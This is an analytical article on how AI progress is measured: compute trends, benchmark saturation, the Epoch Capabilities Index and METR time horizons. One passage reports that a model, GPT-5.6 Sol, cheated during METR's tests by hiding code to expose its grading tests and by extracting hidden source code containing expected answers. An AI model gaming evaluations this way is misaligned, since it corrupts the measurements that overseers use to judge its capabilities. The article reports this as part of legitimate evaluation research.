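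McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores with large compute budgets, mainly because they could solve harder problems and did so more consistently. A fixed budget can therefore hide part of the improvement between generations. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at the same budgets across a wide range, because an evaluator who raises the limit for each new model could mistake the effect of extra compute for a better model.

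Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that inference costs can rise because models take on longer jobs, not only because developers use more tokens to get better results. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person's wage hasn't changed.

### What compute can still predict

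Compute is most useful for predicting what would happen if its supply stopped growing so fast. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models both grew exponentially until 2025, and at nearly the same rate. Any two exponential trends will line up like this, whether or not one causes the other, so they also built a model of the connection. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too. If $g_C$ is the growth rate of research compute, the time horizon grows at

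$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the effect of effective compute on the time horizon. The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and $\lambda/\beta$, the returns to research, represents the effect of better algorithms that come from more experiments. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons.

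By the same reasoning, when growth in compute drops from fourfold to twofold a year in the earlier example, algorithmic progress also slows, from threefold to about 1.7-fold. Effective compute then grows only 3.5-fold a year instead of sixfold, a slowdown of 50% rather than 28%.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, ten times the training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the comparison covered only two families, and most of the time horizons came from benchmark scores rather than direct tests.

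The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. Adding human researchers barely changes the result, since halving compute growth would still slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%. AI systems that greatly improve algorithms without more experiments would change it much more, but the model rules them out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, predicted a milder slowdown because companies would respond by investing more in algorithms. In 2024, the growth of time horizons also seems to have sped up without a matching jump in training compute, which strict proportionality doesn't easily explain. A slowdown of 28% to 50% is a reasonable range for the example, provided that AI doesn't take over much of the research.

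In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute growth slows from about 2028, as it does in OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for later milestones because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown.

Forecasters would have some notice of such a slowdown, because data centres take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes how the group uses satellite images and building permits to estimate each centre's power, computing capacity and completion date. These records show how much capacity developers will have, but not how they will use it.

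Compute also gives a rough lower bound on capability. A competent developer with enough chips for a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run can probably match what others have already done with that much compute and published methods. Compute doesn't give an upper bound, because the developer may do far better with a new method.

As methods improve, the lower bound rises on the capability that a given amount of training compute can produce. This is a problem for laws that apply only above a fixed amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take $10^{24}$ FLOP in a little over four years at the low end, or in less than 14 months at the high end.

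## What does the slope of a benchmark show?

Compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, so most claims about the pace of AI progress rest on test scores. People usually look at the slope, which is how many percentage points the best model gains in a year. The slope of a single benchmark can mislead badly, because it depends on how hard the test is for current models as well as on how fast they improve.

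A common formula for the share of questions a model answers correctly is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(a(C-D)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability and $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The number $a$ sets how sharply the score responds to capability, and it is high when all the questions are about equally hard. Suppose $a = 1$ and capability rises by exactly one unit a year:

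| Year | $C - D$ | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Progress here is steady, but someone who followed the test for the first four years would report that progress had tripled in speed, and someone who started in year 4 would report that it was stalling.

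At a score of $p$, each unit of capability adds about $a\,p(1-p)$ to the score, where $a$ is the benchmark's slope. With $a = 1$, that is 25 points in the middle of the scale and fewer than 5 at a score of 95%. You could correct for this if you knew $a$, but you can't work it out from a single series of scores. If capability grows by one unit a year, the climb from 12% to 88% takes four years with $a = 1$ and two years with $a = 2$. So when models reach high scores on several benchmarks in quick succession, as Ho and colleagues point out, progress may have sped up, or the questions within each benchmark may just have been similar in difficulty.

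Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from history to genetics, have followed the whole curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The score rose 42.5 points in the first three years and only 3.8 in the next two. Yet GPT-4.1 is about 11 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a large gap on that scale.

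Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, close enough for the differences to be noise. The test is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models, and AI companies have stopped reporting it. Scores on its intended successor, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. That put the exam on the steep part of the curve, where a given amount of progress raises scores the most.

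### What else moves a score

A few bad questions can hide half of the progress near the top of a test. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If 100% were possible, the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 would correspond to about 0.4 units of capability (with $a = 1$), but with a ceiling of 93.5% it corresponds to about 0.8.

Leaked questions push scores the other way. If a test's questions and answers get into the training data, a model can recall answers it couldn't work out, a problem known as contamination. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that contamination can distort measurements of pace even when removing the suspect tests barely changes the ranking of models, which people sometimes cite as a reason to play the problem down. Zhu estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores and found that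 the price of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year (roughly a halving). Dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking almost identical (0.998, where 1 is a perfect match) but changed the estimated distances between models. This moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the whole decline, though some of that shift may come from having a different mix of tests rather than from leaks.

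Developers can also prepare a model for a test without seeing its questions, by training it on similar tasks. Ho and colleagues found signs of this when they compared models' actual scores with the scores predicted from their overall capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies concentrate on different skills. If so, the slope of a coding benchmark partly reflects how much a company focuses on coding, and it would overstate progress in other skills.

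Finally, a test may be only loosely related to the ability it is named after. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that top its index of "general capability".

### How to join tests that different models took

Because each benchmark is informative only for a few years, measuring a longer trend means linking easy tests to hard ones. Ho and colleagues' "Rosetta Stone" method, which underlies the ECI, does this by applying the same S-shaped curve to every model $m$ and benchmark $b$:

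$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)).$$

Each model gets one capability, $C_m$, which is the same on every test. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$.

This also connects models with no test in common. For example, if an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, an old model that scores 27% on the easy test is one unit below that test's difficulty, and a new model that scores 73% on the hard test is one unit above that test's difficulty. A third model took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. It is two units above the easy test and one below the hard test, so the tests are three units apart. The new model must therefore be $1 + 3 + 1 = 5$ units ahead of the old one.

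The real dataset is much larger than this example and has many gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since these provide few links between benchmarks. From the scores they estimated 255 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) by minimizing the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They didn't use release dates or compute figures, so the steady rise in capability over time wasn't built into the method.

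The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues settled this by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points.

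Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and each set a record for its type of model. This choice of models therefore makes the ECI rise by 20 points over those 14 months by definition, so a pace in ECI points is a comparison with the pace in that period. Ratios between two paces avoid this problem.

The curve describes the data fairly well. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. In a tougher test, Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. FrontierMath explained 97%, but on only about ten models.

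Estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest tests. When every model scores near zero, the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, so a very hard test looks much like an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

### Can the method catch a sudden acceleration?

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon the index would show an acceleration, for example if AI began to automate AI research. They simulated scores for models in a scenario where the pace of progress suddenly rose two-, four- or eightfold while benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. Then they fitted two straight lines to the frontier and looked for a large enough change in slope. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did.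 Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

The method often raises false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If progress really accelerated in 20 of every 100 periods and the method detected all 20, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so most of its alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to decide when to investigate further.

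On real scores, it found that the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just under its twofold threshold for declaring an acceleration.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI examined this bend more closely using ECI scores up to December 2025. The best fit was again a line that bends in April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points for the earlier pace and 13 to 18 for the later one. The pace may have risen by as little as 1.3-fold or as much as 3.1-fold. The bent line beat a straight one in 80–90% of reruns on resampled data, depending on the criterion.

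The estimates for early models are very uncertain. To get a longer history, Epoch AI loosened its usual rules to include models from before 2023, some with only three benchmark results. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from January 2022, has an estimated score of 110, but its true score could be between 94 and 127, a range equal to about four years of progress at 8 points a year. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially without these models. But the trend is based on only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well as a sharp bend.

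The bend also seems too early to fit the usual explanation for the acceleration, which is reasoning models. The interval for the bend ends in August, before the first of these models appeared in September 2024. This is probably because Epoch AI required the lines before and after the bend to meet. In its latest trend analysis, with data up to September 1, 2026, it fitted separate lines to reasoning models and older models. The line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in September 2024, when the line for older models had reached only 132.6. Lines that have to meet can't jump by almost 5 points, so the climb has to start earlier. Extended backwards, the two separate lines cross in about February 2024, near the supposed bend.

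### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI allowed for such a jump in its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index of WeirdML V2, the set of machine-learning problems. For mathematics, Epoch AI pooled results on individual questions from several competitions and benchmarks, including FrontierMath. For WeirdML V2, it first corrected for lucky guesses and problems where a perfect score is impossible.

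It then fitted eight curves to each measure, where $y$ is capability and $t$ is time:

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $a + bt$ | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A possible jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with a bend if the data support it | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | A pace that rises very slowly |
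| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | A pace that rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$ | A pace that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | A pace that doubles at regular intervals |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | An infinite pace at the date $t_0$ |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured the prediction error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. To check that the results didn't depend on the choice of models, it prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. It also removed pieces of the data to see whether a different curve would then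 predict best.

The reasoning split predicted best for the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, but several curves with a steadily rising pace did nearly as well. This makes forecasting difficult, because the reasoning split implies a constant pace from now on, while the hyperbola implies explosive growth.

The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight that no forecaster had at the time, because Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had turned out to be important. The "reasoning" label covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other. Developers were using more reinforcement learning, letting models use more computing power per answer, and training them to reason in text. The data can't show which of these mattered most.

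The straight line fit best only for WeirdML V2, perhaps because, as Epoch AI suggests, developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on tasks that allow so few attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics. They also overlap, since FrontierMath results feed into both the mathematics index and the ECI. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress sped up in those two fields, but much weaker evidence that it sped up in AI generally.

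Newer evidence from robotics suggests that acceleration can spread to other fields. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) presents the company's own index of robot control, which compares systems by their odds of beating a reference system. The best system's relative capability rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months, which is about ten times the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. Part of the reason is that people now use general language models to control robots, and these models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Three months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but a change this large is unlikely to be noise alone.

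### The latest trend and a revision

In the September analysis, the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for older models. Thirteen record-setting models lie close to the reasoning-model trend line. Extending that line to November 12, 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record.

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 from November 9 is at the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the trend. If the trend had not changed, a score that high would turn up about one time in 20. That may be a sign of acceleration, but people are watching many models and indices for such signs, and one will eventually look unusual by chance.

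The comparison also mixes two methods, because Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model in November. The new model gives a range of plausible scores with a probability for each. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives the uncertainty estimates a sounder basis and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues, for example, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. They report that the switch moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

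Individual scores can move further. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, and by November its score was 169. Additional test results may have contributed to the increase, along with the new method. Astra had already been released, yet its score rose by the equivalent of two and a half months of progress on the current trend.

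A week after the switch, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* to the way the new version treats perfect scores. In any method of this kind, a perfect score corresponds to infinite capability on the S-shaped curve, so the analyst may have to replace it with a slightly lower score. With a slope of 1, treating 100% as 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, while treating it as 99.9% puts the model 6.9 units above. The best models get the most perfect scores, so this choice could affect the scores that people use to look for an acceleration.

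### One number for uneven abilities

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. The good fit seems to support this, as does an analysis by Greg Burnham that Ho and colleagues cite. Burnham looked for the patterns that explain most of the differences between models' scores and found two. The main one was general capability, much as the ECI measures it. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

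But a strong general factor doesn't prove that the abilities depend on each other. Height and vocabulary both increase as children age, though neither causes the other. Newer AI models likewise do better at most things because they have more compute and better training. Scores on unrelated skills would then rise together, and a single number would fit them well, as long as companies kept improving all of them. If a company focused on one skill, the fit would get worse.

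Current models are already uneven enough for this to matter. Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch AI's index. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If these scales are comparable, Astra's mathematics was about five months ahead of its programming. On a different composite, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2 overall, but ahead of it in robotics and in scientific work that models do as agents.

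Some abilities may hardly be improving at all. In July 2026 Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly, and Bogaart and colleagues report little evidence that the models learned from experience. An employer who needs an assistant that improves on the job would not have learned this from the rise in the ECI.

A single average score is still reasonable for comparing generations of models, because nearly every skill improves from one generation to the next. It is much less reliable for comparing two models from the same month, or for judging whether a particular danger is getting closer. Someone worried about cyberattacks needs the trend in cybersecurity skills, which can differ from the average.

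### When the tests change

A composite index has to replace its tests as they saturate, and this can change the measured pace without any change in the models. Suppose capability in mathematics rises by 10 points a year and in software by 20, and an index gives them equal weight. After two years the index has risen by 30. If its makers then add software tests until software counts for two-thirds of the index, the rise for the same models becomes about 33. Recalculating the whole history with the new weights would make progress look slightly faster throughout, while rescoring only the newest models would produce a jump of about 3 points that looks like an acceleration.

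Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, used Artificial Analysis's index until November 2026. Version 5 of that index rescored only the newest models, so Globaia had to switch to the ECI to keep a continuous history.

Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds models or tests, which prevents artificial jumps but changes past scores. Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, scores 119.1 in the analysis of data up to December 2025 and 122.6 in the one from September 2026. Scores near the frontier moved less, with Gemini 3 Pro going from 154.0 to 153.1. Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to the index in the summer of 2026 alone. Comparisons between new and old ECI scores should therefore use the same version of the index.

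The results also depend on how Epoch AI divides tests into benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone method uses each benchmark's average score, not the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. A field with many separate benchmarks, such as mathematics, therefore carries more weight than one with a single large test.

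Like changes of scale, these revisions affect findings about order and dates less than findings about distance. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Recalculating scores by a few points is unlikely to overturn a difference that large. But shorter leads don't necessarily mean faster progress, because more frequent releases also shorten them.

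## Does the length of tasks AI can complete give a better measure?

Someone who doesn't know the ECI can't interpret a score of 174. METR's time horizon is easier to understand because it is measured in human working time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people in AI share the chart of these time horizons. It also quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which calls the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

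### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first chooses the tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 took between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems meant to take eight hours each. These examples show the range:

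| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the file of shell commands from a list of four |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script to convert data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster, using custom code for graphics chips |

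METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, for example, the length is 2 hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.

Next, METR gives a model the tools it needs and runs it on each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

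Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If $p$ is the probability that the model succeeds on a task of length $t$,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% the left side is $\ln 4$, which gives a shorter horizon of $2^{(\alpha-\ln 4)/\beta}$.

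Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope $\beta$ of about 0.6. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of 2 hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, and it succeeds on about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 2 hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long list of short tasks also doesn't count as a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

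The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human completion times come from people who were new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes.

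Horizons also vary widely between fields. Thomas Kwa writes in a METR note on the measure's limitations that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making real coffee at about 2 minutes.

An employer can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon either. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and METR can't measure horizons at such high rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

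### How fast have time horizons grown?

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

METR (2026) revised the series in January, enlarging the test to 228 tasks and raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In the new version, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown 6.9-fold a year. Measured from 2024, the doubling time is 89 days (17-fold a year), compared with 109 days (about 10-fold a year) on the old tasks. Moving the start by one year therefore changed the measured pace more than changing the tasks did.

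The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system, and reports 80% horizons. The table compares estimates from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* with METR's.

| Series | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 50% | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
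| METR, January 2026 | 50% | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 80% | – | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

AISI's February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either AISI trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because they could solve almost all of its tasks. Only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

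They did this with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which is low for current models. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the limit so it can compare models over time, but this means the series understates what newer models can do.

AISI's harder tests are two simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of them, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the other, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had reported weaker results for an earlier version. A chart with one point per model release can leave out progress between versions of the same model.

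### How the test ran out of long tasks

To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it had too few. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, a month after introducing it.

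Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. On May 8, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic setup. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score its work. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mostly on what METR did with these runs:

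| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the widest interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data on several long tasks, which left little to determine where the curve lies. Counting those runs as failures is stricter, but the model might have solved some of the tasks if it had been unable to cheat.

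METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. This was reasonable for a quick safety judgement, but it meant interpreting the measure by the trend that METR had built it to find. That approach would make it hard to recognise a model that really had broken away from the trend.

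In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's replacement, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, faster than the trend since 2023 in the January revision. The longest tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but their lengths are estimates, so the highest values in this series depend more on guesswork.

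Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging what is worth testing is part of AI research, so a week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers doesn't show that a model could do a researcher's job for a week.

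### Do errors in the human times change the trend?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the tasks in the 228-task version. Long tasks are affected most, because timing several people for a day or more is expensive and many of them fail the task.

If METR overestimates how long every task takes people by the same factor, it overestimates every horizon by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error varies with task length. Suppose that METR's eight-hour tasks really take four hours, while its one-minute estimates are correct. Progress from one minute to eight hours is 8.9 doublings, and correcting the error leaves 7.9. The doubling time would rise only slightly, from seven months to 7.9 months.

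Over a shorter period, the same error matters much more. Progress from one hour to eight hours is three doublings, but only two if the longer tasks actually take four hours. A doubling time of four months would then become six. Kwa defends the long-run trend because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. But he also relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that errors in estimating how long the long tasks take could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

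ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, since people who give up on a task presumably would have needed longer.
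- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

No one has tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, it underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### Are the tasks too few, too familiar or too clean?

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training it on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR has since added tasks and keeps most of them private to prevent models from learning the answers, but a company can still train on the same topics.

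According to the same critique, a time horizon may add little to an ordinary benchmark score. This is true of how models rank. If all models attempt the same tasks and their curves have the same slope, a model's horizon depends only on its share of successful runs, weighted by task. But the human times still determine how far apart the models' horizons are.

A more serious problem is that the tasks are unusually clean. They come with clear instructions and a program that scores the answer, and they don't require knowledge of a larger project or cooperation with other people. Companies can use this kind of problem for reinforcement learning. Kwa concedes that it is hard to make automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. When METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, measured performance fell substantially, partly because code can pass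 its tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers.

METR's best reply is that models improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, although they did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was new or the environment changed during the work. If real work is harder by a constant factor, the horizon is too high, but its growth rate is still right.

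The reply covers only the range of messiness in METR's tests, which is much narrower than in real jobs. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the gap is growing. If so, the chart also overstates the pace. His extrapolation from benchmarks puts the frontier horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. Part of that ratio comes from comparing the best available models with the ones OpenAI was measuring, so his 33-fold gap for matching models is the fairer figure.

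### Is human time a good scale of difficulty?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* questions whether time can express every kind of difficulty. Its example is the discovery of the laws of electromagnetism, where more people or more hours might not have produced the right idea. OpenAI found something similar with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours involved, but it didn't correlate with how often models succeeded. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

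*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tests the assumption on METR's own tasks by replacing $\log_2 t$ in the logistic equation with a flexible curve $f(\log_2 t)$ fitted to the data. The curve is close to a straight line overall but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

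GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes two years later. The frontier crossed most of the flat stretch between those two models, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the scale. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, from about an hour to more than 10 hours.

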